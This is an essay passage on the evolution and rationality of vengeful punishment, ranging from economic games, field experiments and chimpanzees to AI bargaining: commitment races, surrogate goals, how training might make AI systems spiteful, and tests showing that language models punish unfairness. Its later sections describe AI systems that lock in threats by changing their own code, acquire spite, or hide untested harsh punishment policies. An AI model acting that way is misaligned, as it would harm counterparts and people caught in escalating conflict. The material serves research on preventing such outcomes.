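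In every population some people paid to punish, and they did so more often when the split was more unequal. The amount of punishment varied widely between populations. In several, people also rejected offers of more than half, which neither anger at unfairness nor a dislike of being behind can explain. People's views on which offers deserve refusal depend on where they live, just as antisocial punishment varies between cities.

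People in the more punitive populations also gave more away in a dictator game, where nobody can punish them. Henrich and colleagues took this to be consistent with genes and culture evolving together, as in the group-selection account. Fear of punishment can't directly explain generosity in this game, but it might do so indirectly if people who grow up among punishers get used to sharing. The study's firmest finding is that costly punishment isn't limited to students or market economies. An inherited disposition could produce such widespread punishment, but it would have to be very flexible, and in the least punitive populations a proposer would have little to fear from it.

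### Litter on a station platform

People who punish in games know that the experimenter has given them a way to punish. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) reports an experiment on people who didn't know they were in one. At the two largest railway stations in Cologne, a woman threw either an empty coffee cup or a large bag of rubbish on the platform in front of someone standing alone. Colleagues nearby recorded whether the bystander objected or asked her to pick it up.

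About one bystander in five objected. Bystanders objected to the bag only slightly more often than to the cup (21.0% against 18.6%), even though passengers in a survey said that the bag bothered them more and deserved a stronger reprimand. Balafoutas and colleagues had predicted from earlier laboratory results that 58.5% would react to the bag.

In half of the trials, the woman dropped some books a few seconds later, which gave the bystander a chance to punish her by not helping. Only 9.4% of bystanders in these trials confronted her, and 12.4% helped her. In their 2014 experiment at the same location, 42.9% of people had helped a woman who had not littered. The difference suggests that many more people withheld help because she had littered than confronted her. Some may have wanted to keep away from her rather than punish her, which would have looked the same to the observers. In the 2014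 experiment, too, fewer people confronted an offender when they could refuse to help her instead.

Fear seems to explain much of the restraint. Among survey respondents who said the litter would bother them but they wouldn't react, 53.7% gave fear of retaliation as the reason when the litter was a cup, and 67% when it was a bag. A person who drops a bag of rubbish may seem more likely to retaliate. In a laboratory game, by contrast, punishing a worse offender usually carries no extra risk. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* also found that the choice between confronting offenders and punishing them indirectly depends on the risk of retaliation, as well as on emotions and the benefit of changing the offenders' behaviour.

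Littering harms the public rather than one person, so these results count more against theories in which people punish for the group than against the commitment theory. A passenger might well react differently if the woman threw the cup at him. But the passengers were annoyed and mostly did nothing, so annoyance alone doesn't commit people to act. And a woman who gets no help with her books may never connect this with her littering, in which case she has no reason to stop.

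### Chimpanzees and other animals

Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, gave captive chimpanzees a way to take revenge. Two chimpanzees sat in facing cages with food on a wheeled table between them, and one had a rope that could collapse the table (Los Angeles Times, *In some ways, chimps found to behave better than humans*). When the other chimpanzee stole the food by sliding the table out of reach, the one with the rope collapsed it 50% of the time (Live Science, *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed*). Jensen recalled that the victims turned into "exploding black balls of rage".

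Half or more of that anger may have been frustration. Christine Kenneally's *Simian crime and punishment* reports that chimpanzees also collapsed the table 30% of the time when they could see food but not reach it. They did so equally often whether or not another chimpanzee was eating the food, so they weren't trying to spoil its meal. Smithsonian Magazine's *Animal Insight* adds that they didn't punish a chimpanzee when a human gave it their food. Theft therefore explains about 20 percentage points of the retaliation, and there was no added retaliation when a chimpanzee was merely worse off than another.

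We would expect this pattern if retaliation serves to deter. *Punishment*, a review of its possible functions, argues that punishers should respond to the harm done to them if they aim to deter, and to the difference in payoffs if they want equality or advantage. People in laboratory experiments respond to the difference at least as much as to the harm, so by this test chimpanzees fit the deterrence account better than humans do.

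The chimpanzees that took revenge are poor examples of commitment, though, because they gave up almost nothing to do it. A robbed chimpanzee had already lost its food, so collapsing the table took only the effort of pulling a rope. Chimpanzees almost never collapsed the table while they were eating from it. In *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) tested chimpanzees in a game where a responder must sacrifice its own food to punish. They found that the chimpanzees behaved like the selfish players of economic theory. In *Theft in an ultimatum game*, Kaiser, Jensen and colleagues added theft to the game, tested chimpanzees and bonobos, and concluded that neither species was sensitive to unfairness.

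Chimpanzees don't seem to punish on behalf of others either. *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees* (Riedl, Jensen and colleagues, 2012) found that dominant chimpanzees retaliated against thieves who took their own food. National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged* reports that they did nothing about thefts from others, even close relatives. Revenge is also easy for a dominant animal, which has little to fear from the one it punishes. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* found that apes paid back a selfish partner about half the time, compared with about 90% for young children.

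*Monkeys express spite toward those who have more* (Hathaway, 2016) reports a Yale experiment in which capuchin monkeys collapsed a partner's table even when the partner merely had more food. Humans and capuchins both show spite, but chimpanzees, which are more closely related to us, apparently don't. Either chimpanzees lost the spite their ancestors had, or humans and capuchins evolved it separately.

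Some other animals retaliate in ways that resemble human feuds and extortion. Vervet monkeys that have lost food to another monkey attack the thief's relatives, according to *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment*. Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and, according to *Human and nonhuman norms*, destroy the nest if the owners throw the egg out. Much like a racketeer, the cowbird needs no sense of grievance to do this. It may also benefit directly, since the owners may build a new nest where the cowbird can lay again.

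### If revenge is older than bargaining

Retaliation by the victim is common in many species, and *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes costly punishment as "rare and old" rather than specifically human. If so, anger can't have first evolved to back up threats in human bargaining. The ancient form of payback that Wiegman proposes would be enough to explain a chimpanzee's rage at a thief.

However, the commitment theory doesn't require bargaining to have come first. A thief only needs to know which of its neighbours fight back, and chimpanzees that live together know each other well. Selection could also have kept an old reaction and put it to new use, as Frank's view of evolution would suggest. Humans would then have added anger at a stingy offer, where nobody has taken anything, and a willingness to give up something of value to act on that anger. These make a threat credible even when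 carrying it out would leave the one who made it worse off, and the apes in these experiments show little sign of either.

Researchers could test whether the older reaction already deters by comparing how often animals steal from a hot-tempered individual and from a milder one of the same rank and strength, when neither has ever retaliated against them. If they steal less from the hot-tempered one, its temper protects it in advance, as the commitment theory requires. If only the animals it has already attacked leave it alone, the lesson it taught them is enough to explain why it retaliates.

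## Whether a rational agent would choose to be vengeful

People don't choose the temper they are born with, but one can ask whether they would have chosen it. Frank asked this in 1987 about a self-interested person who can choose his own tastes. Anyone who designs an agent actually faces this choice, and may be able to include some parts of vengefulness and leave out others.

### Choosing a temper in advance

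In one of Frank's examples, retold in the magazine Prospect, a neighbour lets his cattle stray into a farmer's wheat. The farmer can't convincingly threaten to sue, because a lawsuit would cost him more than the wheat is worth. But if the neighbour knows the farmer is a man who would sue out of fury, he is more likely to keep his cattle away. The farmer is better off with the temper, provided he doesn't have to act on it too often.

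The deterrence game shows how often is too often. Suppose a second mover can bind himself to punish every grab, and let x be the chance that the first mover grabs anyway, because she missed the warning or didn't believe it. He then averages 13(1 − x) dollars, which is better than always accepting $3 if x is below 10/13, or about 77%. (This is the 23% threshold from the evolutionary models, counted in failures instead of successes.)

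Each time a first mover defies him, he loses the $3 he could have kept and she loses $17. If half of first movers defy him, he still earns more than he would by accepting low offers, but half of his games end with $20 destroyed. He counts only his own $3 of that loss when deciding.

Suppose instead that the person choosing values each of her dollars at a fraction w of one of his own. Committing is then worth (13 + 7w)(1 − x) to him, and accepting is worth 3 + 17w. If w is a quarter, he should commit only if x is below about 51%, and if w is a half, only if x is below about 30%. If he cares about her money as much as his own, he should never commit, because only punishment reduces their combined payoff. A benevolent designer would need a further reason to choose commitment, for example that people who fear robbery stop producing anything worth taking.

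### The dispute over follow-through

An agent chooses its temper before the grab and punishes after it, when punishing gains it nothing. In the 1980s, philosophers writing about nuclear weapons argued over whether this makes the punishment irrational. A government may have the best chance of preventing an attack if it sincerely intends to retaliate, yet have no reason to retaliate once it has been attacked.

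MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, summarizes Gauthier's 1984 view that if it is rational to adopt an intention, it is rational to act on it. Suppose a fifth of first movers would grab despite a threat. A second mover who sincerely intends to punish averages $10.40, so it is rational for him to adopt that intention. On Gauthier's view, it is also rational for him to punish a grab, though this costs him $3 and gains him nothing. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, likewise held that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

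The philosophers Gregory Kavka and Derek Parfit thought it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. David Lewis sided with Kavka in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He argued that forming the intention to retaliate may be right, because it is the best way to prevent a war, while retaliating would be wrong, because it would only add to the dead. Gauthier had said that one can't consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the actions it requires. Lewis replied that his two verdicts don't conflict, because they are about different actions.

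Kavka's "toxin puzzle" illustrates the disagreement. A rich scholar who is very good at reading intentions will pay a woman $1 million at midnight if she then intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day, but she doesn't have to drink it to keep the money. Kavka thinks it can't be rational to drink, since by morning the money has either arrived or not. But if she knows at midnight that she will have no reason to drink, she can't intend to, so she doesn't get the money.

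Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thinks she should be the sort of person who drinks the toxin. He argues that she would happily spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight, if the scholar would accept this as proof of her intention. She can get the same million without the unpleasant night by simply making up her mind to drink.

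By this time, however, Gauthier had changed his mind about threats. He now compared carrying out a commitment with never having made it. In his example, a farmer promises to help his neighbour with the harvest if the neighbour helps him first. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he would lose nothing by breaking the promise. If he keeps it, he is still better off than if he had made no promise and harvested alone, so keeping it is rational.

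A failed threat doesn't pass this test. A second mover who punishes a grab gets nothing, but he would have had $3 if he had never made a threat. On the earlier view, he should still honour the threat because it had been a good bet. Gauthier came to think that the second mover should take the failure into account, since he made the threat believing it was his best course and has now learned that it wasn't.

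A threat can pass the test if it belongs to a wider policy. Suppose the second mover plays ten games and punishes the two first movers who defy him. He earns $104 overall, even after the cost of punishing them, compared with $30 if he had always accepted. Gauthier's example is a firm that retaliates against every competitor who cuts prices, even when retaliating loses it money. The policy can't include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, which would wipe out all the policy's gains if carried out. He accepts that this limits his earlier defence of deterrence.

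The second mover might object that he should compare punishing every grab with punishing every grab except this one, which would earn him $3 more. Gauthier answers that nobody can sincerely adopt a policy while planning to make exceptions. That would explain why the second mover can't plan the exception in advance, but it is less clear why he couldn't make one later.

Gauthier in 1984, Kavka, Parfit and Lewis could all advise someone to become an agent that punishes, if the threat is likely enough to work. They disagree about whether to call the punishment rational, but much of that dispute is about the word and doesn't change the advice. Gauthier's later argument has a practical consequence, because it implies that in a single game, reasoning alone won't make the agent carry out the threat. The agent needs something else, such as a taste for revenge.

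In a footnote, Lewis considers the objection that to implant an intention in himself, a person would have to implant a desire that moves him to fulfil it, and fulfilling it would then be rational because it would satisfy that desire. He replies that it would be rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire doesn't fit with the rest of what the person wants. This seems right about a man who punishes in a rage and regrets it the next day, but less right about someone who has wanted revenge for years and arranged his life around it.

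### Deciding as if others had read the decision

Some decision theorists think that a rational agent can follow through on punishment without a taste for revenge. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including in other people's predictions. After a grab, such an agent chooses the response that would have served it best given that the first mover may have predicted it, rather than the response that gains it the most from then on.

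Suppose the first mover correctly predicts whether the second mover will punish with probability a, and shares only if she expects him to. If he is a punisher, he gets $13 when she is right and nothing when she is wrong, an average of 13a. If he accepts whatever she does, he gets $3 when she is right and $13 when she mistakes him for a punisher, an average of 13 − 10a. He does better as a punisher if a is above 13/23, or about 57%. The observers who judged photographs in Amsterdam were right 54.8% of the time, which would fall just short, though choosing between two faces isn't quite the same task. If first movers don't try to predict what he will do, he has no reason to punish under this theory.

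The same reasoning supports resisting threats. If a shopkeeper would never pay protection money, and a racketeer can tell, he gains nothing by threatening to burn down her shop. But the racketeer can reason in the same way. If he would burn down the shop of anyone who refused, and she can tell, she has a reason to pay. Each does best if the other gives in, and the theory doesn't obviously settle which of them should.

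One proposal is to punish only as often as needed to deter, although anger is unlikely ever to be that precise. In the deterrence game, the second mover would punish a grab 60% of the time. The first mover would then average $6.80 by grabbing, slightly less than the $7 she gets by sharing, so she still has a reason to share. If she grabs anyway, he averages $1.20, whereas certain punishment would leave both with nothing.

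A commenter on DiGiovanni (2026), *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, expects intelligent agents to solve bargaining in this way, because nobody has a reason to threaten an agent with such a policy. (CLR, the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems.) DiGiovanni replies that the other side may have committed itself earlier, when it expected a different policy, so it would be too late to deter it. He also thinks it is debatable whether functional decision theory, as usually defined, implies never giving in.

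### Agents that can read each other's programs

All of these arguments depend on the first mover knowing what the second mover is like. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, doubt that she can reliably learn this from his emotions. They distinguish "subjective" commitment, which rests on a person's feelings and values, from "objective" commitment, which rests on losses that the outside world will impose if he changes course. Frank and others had argued that a long record of consistent behaviour reveals someone's true disposition, because faking it for years would take too many resources and too much effort. Fessler and Quintelier reply that spies do fake it for years. Also, the resources and effort a person has already put into looking honest can't be recovered, so they give him no reason to stay honest when a large enough chance to cheat comes along.

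Other people can inspect an objective commitment more easily, though they can still be fooled. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can commit to going straight by throwing his steering wheel out of the window. The other driver can see the wheel but can't be sure that it came from that car.

Writing a disposition as a computer program can let others inspect it. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player might submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. Two players who submit this program cooperate, even if they never meet again. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then cheat. Tennenholtz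 called such a result a program equilibrium.

These programs carry out a threat without any anger. In the deterrence game, the second mover can submit a program that punishes every grab, and a first mover who reads it will share. The chance that she recognises him rises from about 10% with photographs to 100%. She still has to be sure that the program he shows her is the one that will run, and that he can't replace it after she has grabbed.

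Reading each other's programs doesn't settle who gives way, though. She could submit a program that grabs no matter what his program does. If he designs his program to adapt to hers, he accepts $3, and if she designs hers to adapt to his, she shares. If neither program adapts, they both get nothing.

### Committing too soon

A commitment to grab regardless helps the first mover only if the second mover sees it before he commits. If he has already committed to punishing, her commitment leaves her with nothing instead of $7. If he was never going to commit, she would have got $17 anyway. So she has a reason to commit early, and he has a reason to commit before he learns that she has.

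Daniel Kokotajlo describes this situation in *The Commitment Races problem*. He calls agents that care only about consequences bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. The outcome depends on the order in which they learn about each other, which can differ from chronological order. Together they would do better to think for longer before committing, but each gains by committing while it still knows very little.

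In Kokotajlo's worst case, two AI systems, neither of them a bully, each decide to resist and heavily punish bullying, but they disagree about what counts as bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $20, and Ben has no use for more than $10. The Nash solution gives them $10 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann $13.33 and Ben $6.67, two thirds of what each could have hoped for. If Ann follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Ben follows the Nash solution, they claim $23.33 in total, and each is committed to fighting the other's claim as bullying.

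Angry people have the same problem, since each side in a feud usually thinks the other started it. But people can calm down. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but couldn't carry out the threat. An AI system might be able to make such a threat binding by changing its own code.

It is unclear how serious the problem is. Kokotajlo says he holds his claims weakly, and they rest on argument rather than experiments. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent can escape the race by committing itself before simulating the other side. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposal might keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating to disaster.

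### What a designer could leave out

A designer who wants an agent to deter people needs it to follow through on its threats and others to know that it will. Human vengefulness includes much more than deterrence requires.

People who take revenge often enjoy the other person's loss. In the deterrence game, suppose each dollar the first mover loses is worth t dollars to the second mover. As before, he punishes a grab if t is above 3/17 (about 0.18). But if t is above 13/17 (about 0.76), punishing her is worth more to him than the $13 he gets when she shares. He would then rather she grabbed, so he has a reason to hide his temper or provoke her. A designer can avoid this risk by making an agent that follows through without enjoying her loss, but if that isn't possible, the designer should keep t only a little above 3/17.

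A more severe punishment can partly make up for a less credible threat. If the first mover is certain that he will punish her, he needs to take only a little over $10 of her $17 to deter her from grabbing. If she thinks punishment is 80% likely, he needs to take more than $12.50, and if she thinks it is 59% likely, he needs to take nearly all of it. So an agent whose commitments others can check should also be milder. Friedman and Singh's avengers likewise became milder as other people got better at reading them.

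Judging when punishment has gone on too long is harder, because even the first punishment comes too late to prevent the grab. An agent has to keep its commitment, but the commitment can include a condition for ending the punishment. For example, the second mover could commit to punishing a grab unless the first mover hands back $11. Handing it back leaves the first mover with $6, less than she would have had by sharing, and the second mover with $14, and no money is destroyed. An apology alone wouldn't be enough, for the reason given earlier, and she would have to hand back more if he noticed only some grabs. The Yanomamö raiders who were still avenging their headman ten years later had apparently set no such limit.

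Revenge can also harm people who were not responsible for the offense. Lewis objected that most victims of American nuclear retaliation would be people who obeyed the Soviet government out of fear and had no part in its decisions. An agent that harms such people to punish their ruler acts much like a racketeer who threatens a shopkeeper's family.

Lewis doubted that people can have only the useful parts of vengefulness. He asked whether a man could really love his country if he had no disposition at all to make its enemies his own, and thought that the two go together, at least psychologically, for people like us. Even if this is true of people, it may not be true of every agent. A designer who writes out a rule for punishing can leave out both the loyalty and the hatred, but one who trains an agent to punish has less control over what else it learns, and the agent may become spiteful as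 well.

### Deterrence without suffering

An agent without these features does less harm when a threat fails. Its designer can also look for ways to protect it that don't depend on anyone suffering.

An agent can maintain a reputation for resisting threats without anger, but only if it follows through. Kokotajlo's example is a child who won't give a bully his lunch money because he expects more bullying if he does. Refusing makes sense as long as the later bullying matters more than what the bully can do to him now. It doesn't if the present threat is severe enough, or if the child doesn't expect to meet other bullies who will hear that he gave in.

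Outside enforcement fails for Frank's farmer because the lawsuit costs more than the wheat. It also fails where there is no authority above both sides, and where an offender can buy off the enforcer, as the first mover could with Schelling's bystander. Fessler and Quintelier point out that enforcers give up at least some time, and won't reliably act unless they get something in return. They think arrangements are most stable when people enforce each other's commitments out of self-interest. In a rotating savings club, for example, every member pays into a pool at each meeting and one member takes it all. Anyone who stops paying after taking the pool has to face the members who would lose money.

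The farmer could also build a fence. In the game, suppose the second mover can spend k dollars to make grabbing impossible. He then gets 13 − k, which is better than accepting grabs if k is below 10, and better than a commitment to punish if k is below 13x, where x is the share of first movers who would defy his threat. If one in five would defy it, he should prefer the fence as long as it costs less than $2.60. A fence hurts nobody, however often people test it, but it is no use if it costs too much or a thief can get around it.

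Another idea is to leave the threat in place but change what the victim loses if someone carries it out. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a 2017 post. In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice fears that someone will threaten to kill her unless she pays, so she makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist now threatens to make the sphere instead, and she gives in as often as before. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she survives.

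A first mover could protect herself in the same way. If she responded to the threat of a sphere exactly as she would to the threat of losing $17, the second mover could deter her with the sphere, and she would keep her $17 even if he carried out the threat. He could accept the sphere if he punishes only to keep a commitment, but he might not if he is vengeful and wants her to be poorer. If he wants her to suffer, the sphere will satisfy him only if it distresses her, and then she has replaced one kind of suffering with another. It would be better if she could respond to the sphere as if it mattered without being distressed by it.

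Surrogate goals can fail in several ways:

- The extortionist may not believe in the new goal. People usually infer what others value from what they do, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. Alice has spent her life avoiding death and has never done anything about platinum. If she starts spending money to prevent spheres, she becomes more convincing, but she wastes the money. An AI system whose goals others could inspect might avoid this problem.
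- He may know something she doesn't. If platinum is unusually expensive for him, he will threaten her life after all. She can make the surrogate a slightly easier target, but this weakens her bargaining position.
- He may threaten both goals at once, to make the threat as large as possible.
- If the change makes threats against her less profitable, extortionists may punish her for making it, and they would direct that punishment at her original goals. If it makes threats more profitable, she will receive more of them.
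- If her relatives adopt different surrogate goals, an extortionist may prefer to threaten her life, because that puts pressure on all of them together.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents built on language models. It aims to have an agent respond in the same way to ordinary and surrogate threats. The paper contrasts this with committing an agent never to give in. A surrogate goal avoids two problems with that commitment, which harms the other side and requires the designer to judge how strong each side's bargaining position is.

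Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in 2022 as a "safe Pareto improvement", a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni describes the rough idea as making conflict less harmful while everyone commits to bargain as if it were as harmful as before. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair, so Ann and Ben could use one without settling which of their rules is correct.

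*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) describes programs that renegotiate. Each program acts as it otherwise would, unless that would lead to conflict. In that case, each proposes an outcome that is better for both, and they accept it if their proposals match. Suppose two AI systems have each locked in a demand for 60% of some resource. If either gave in completely, it would get 40%. Under the conditions in the paper, neither needs to end up with less than that, and they can divide the remaining 20% between them instead of going to war.

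In the deterrence game, renegotiating the punishment can remove the deterrent. The second mover would get $3 if he gave in completely, and the first mover would get $7 if she did. Suppose she grabs, and they renegotiate the punishment so that neither gets less than these amounts. She then gets at least $7, as much as she would have had by sharing, so she loses nothing by grabbing. The threat works only if she decides whether to grab as though he would still destroy everything. DiGiovanni compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. He expects each side to agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so doesn't encourage the other to demand more, and says how to define this condition is an open question.

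A taste for revenge makes a settlement harder to reach. Suppose the first mover has $17, and each dollar she loses is worth 50 cents to the second mover. Destroying all $17 is then worth $8.50 to him. A settlement that leaves him with $3 and her with $7 is worth $8 to him, $3 in money and $5 in pleasure at the $10 she gives up, so he would rather punish her. If he took no pleasure in her loss, he would prefer the $3.

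Earlier commitments can also rule out an improvement. In DiGiovanni's example, a developer forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval, so if a war killed all the humans, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals may also work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, which is difficult if agents are racing to commit. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied commitments that others can verify only afterwards. They showed that in some settings, deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

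DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he is not confident enough to leave this to them. He has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about such improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports early tests of whether models make commitments that unwisely rule them out, and a shortage of people that is holding back the work.

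## How AI systems come to punish

Most of today's AI systems get their behaviour from training rather than from rules written by a designer. An algorithm adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs score well, and nobody directly chooses what goals, if any, the network ends up with. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) examines how training might produce a system that harms others for the sake of it.

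They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. This definition includes vengefulness and hostility to particular groups, so it is broader than a willingness to accept a loss in order to harm people whether or not they did wrong. It excludes agents that punish only as a means to something else. They focus on preferences because an agent has a reason to keep its preferences from being changed later, so a desire to harm others could be hard to remove.

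### Four routes to spite

Training could favour spite because spite works as a commitment. If others believe that a system will accept large losses in a conflict, they may give in to it. This is the evolutionary argument with training in place of natural selection, and Macé and colleagues cite the same indirect evolutionary models. They also warn about games like chicken, where the more likely one player is to drive straight on, the less the other gains by doing so.

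Whether this route works depends on the kind of training. Take a system that plays the second mover in the deterrence game many times, with the money it earns as its reward. If a fraction x of first movers grab and it punishes a fraction p of the grabs, it averages

13(1 − x) + 3x(1 − p)

dollars. As long as x stays fixed, punishing more always lowers this average, so training teaches the system to accept. Punishing is worthwhile only if first movers grab less from systems that punish more, and the training has to give the system credit for that. An algorithm that keeps whichever systems earn most against first movers who adapt to each of them can do so. An algorithm that reinforces each choice by what follows in the same game can't, because a punishment never brings the punisher anything in that game.

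A system can also learn spite when its reward depends on beating others. If the second mover's reward is his money minus hers, accepting a grab scores −14 and punishing it scores 0, so he learns to punish even if nobody can tell in advance that he will. But a first mover with the same kind of reward gets −6 by sharing and 0 by being punished, so she grabs. His threat is credible but doesn't deter her, and both end up with nothing. The incentive to punish is weaker when a system has to beat a large group, since harming one rival then barely improves its rank.

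Imitation is a simpler route. If people retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them, a system that learns to reproduce what people did will learn to retaliate too. Learning from people's preferences could have the same effect. Systems may also pick up habits that merely resemble spite, such as the tendency of human negotiators to overestimate how much one side's gain is the other's loss.

Finally, a system may learn something useful in training and then apply it where it doesn't help. Macé and colleagues suggest that human revenge is misapplied in the same way, since it may have evolved to deter but is sometimes far out of proportion to the offence. I don't find the comparison very convincing, because in Friedman and Singh's model revenge does more harm than the original loss even though it isn't misapplied.

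### Harshness that training never tests

If the threat of a punishment always deters cheating, the punishment is never carried out, so training may not reveal how harsh it is. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a "grim trigger", a policy of cooperating until the other side cheats once and then punishing forever. If training settles on cooperation backed by such a policy, the punishment never happens, so training doesn't select against its harshness.

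Suppose two systems play the deterrence game for 100 rounds, and the second mover can destroy both payoffs in any round. A forgiving second mover does this once after a grab and then starts afresh. A grim one does it in every remaining round, whatever the first mover does. Either policy makes grabbing a mistake, so a first mover who has learned this always shares. Both kinds of second mover then earn $1,300, so the training can't favor one over the other.

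Once the systems are in use, a first mover grabs by mistake in the first round. The forgiving second mover loses $13. The grim one loses all $1,300, and the first mover loses the $700 she would have earned by sharing.

Mistakes during training would help teach forgiveness. If one intended share in a hundred accidentally became a grab, the forgiving second mover would average about $1,287 over the 100 rounds and the grim one about $816. But this works only because the grim policy costs the punisher money. If he could keep hurting her at no cost to himself, both policies would earn him the same however many mistakes she made.

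Macé and colleagues add that training may favour whatever is simplest to learn. A wish to harm cheaters might be simpler to learn than a habit of working out how much punishment each case requires.

### Training against spite

Most of the remedies Macé and colleagues propose follow from the routes by which systems come to punish. Developers could reward a system for benefiting others, and judge it by how much it earns rather than by whether it earns more than other systems. They could replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. Where systems learn from people, developers could filter the examples or tell the demonstrators how to behave towards others. They could also search for situations that provoke a system into conflict, which would expose some of the harshness that ordinary training leaves untested, and penalise spite in those situations.

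Developers may want a system to punish sometimes, so they need tests that separate a system that punishes to deter from one that punishes because it wants the offender to suffer. This is difficult because both may respond the same way when someone grabs something. Macé and colleagues say developers might in principle want a system to carry out the punishments it would have chosen in advance, much as functional decision theory recommends, but they think this may be hard to achieve in practice.

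Making an AI system less spiteful could also make it easier to exploit, because competitors who notice the change may offer it worse deals. This is a concern if the system shares human values to some extent. Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because competitors may not know what shaped the system's preferences or may already have made their own commitments. They also expect the remedies to matter most when developers have failed to give a system the goals they intended, and in that case the system losing bargaining power doesn't share human values anyway.

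The first part of this reply depends on how easily others can see a system's disposition. If first movers in the deterrence game recognise a vengeful system only 10% of the time, roughly the rate inferred for people from the photographs in Amsterdam, the system would gain $1.70 a game by becoming mild. If they recognise it half the time, becoming mild would lose it $3.50 a game. So if other systems can inspect its program, the worry is more serious than Macé and colleagues suggest. They themselves judge that reducing spite is only moderately more likely to do good than harm.

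It is also unclear whether the remedies would last. If motives that form early in training become a system's final goals, developers need to prevent spite early and be able to predict what it would turn into. If those goals depend only on the scoring rule and the network's own tendencies, developers should concentrate on the scoring rule. Macé and colleagues are not confident that either approach would work on a system whose goals have gone wrong.

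### Language models that punish unfairness

Researchers have begun to test whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, punish. The largest comparison with people, *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), used a third-party punishment game. An observer with 10 points saw one player divide 30 points with another. The observer could then reduce the divider's earnings to nothing by giving up a required number of points, between 0 and 9. The study compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 "agents", which were copies of GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 given different personas.

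All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal, but the models treated a 16-14 split of points much like a 20-10 split. The models also gave less weight than people did to the price of punishing, although o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before answering, were more sensitive to it than the other two. GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose.

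These models appear closer to Pinker's doomsday machine than people are, but a model has no use for points, so giving up 9 of them may not be a sacrifice to it in any sense. The evidence is also narrower than the number of agents suggests, because it comes from four models and we can infer little from them about a fifth.

Liu and colleagues asked participants to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, on scales from −100 to 100. The models reported more negative feelings in response to unfair splits than people did. In a second study, they randomly left out the request to rate feelings, and both people and models punished less without it. The request affected o3-mini about as much as it affected people, and affected the other three models more.

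Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions. It is good evidence that a written report of emotion affects the choice that follows. But a language model's output depends on all the text before it, including a rating of −80 that the model has just produced, so the report could increase punishment even if nothing like anger preceded it.

These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, and a model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size did. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose across Google's models.

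Affonso's results are better evidence of how models yield to punishment than of how they inflict it. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds. The prospect of retaliation seems to affect Gemini's choices a great deal and Claude's less, though Affonso can't rule out that Claude just doesn't reason backwards from the end.

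### Groups of agents with the power to punish

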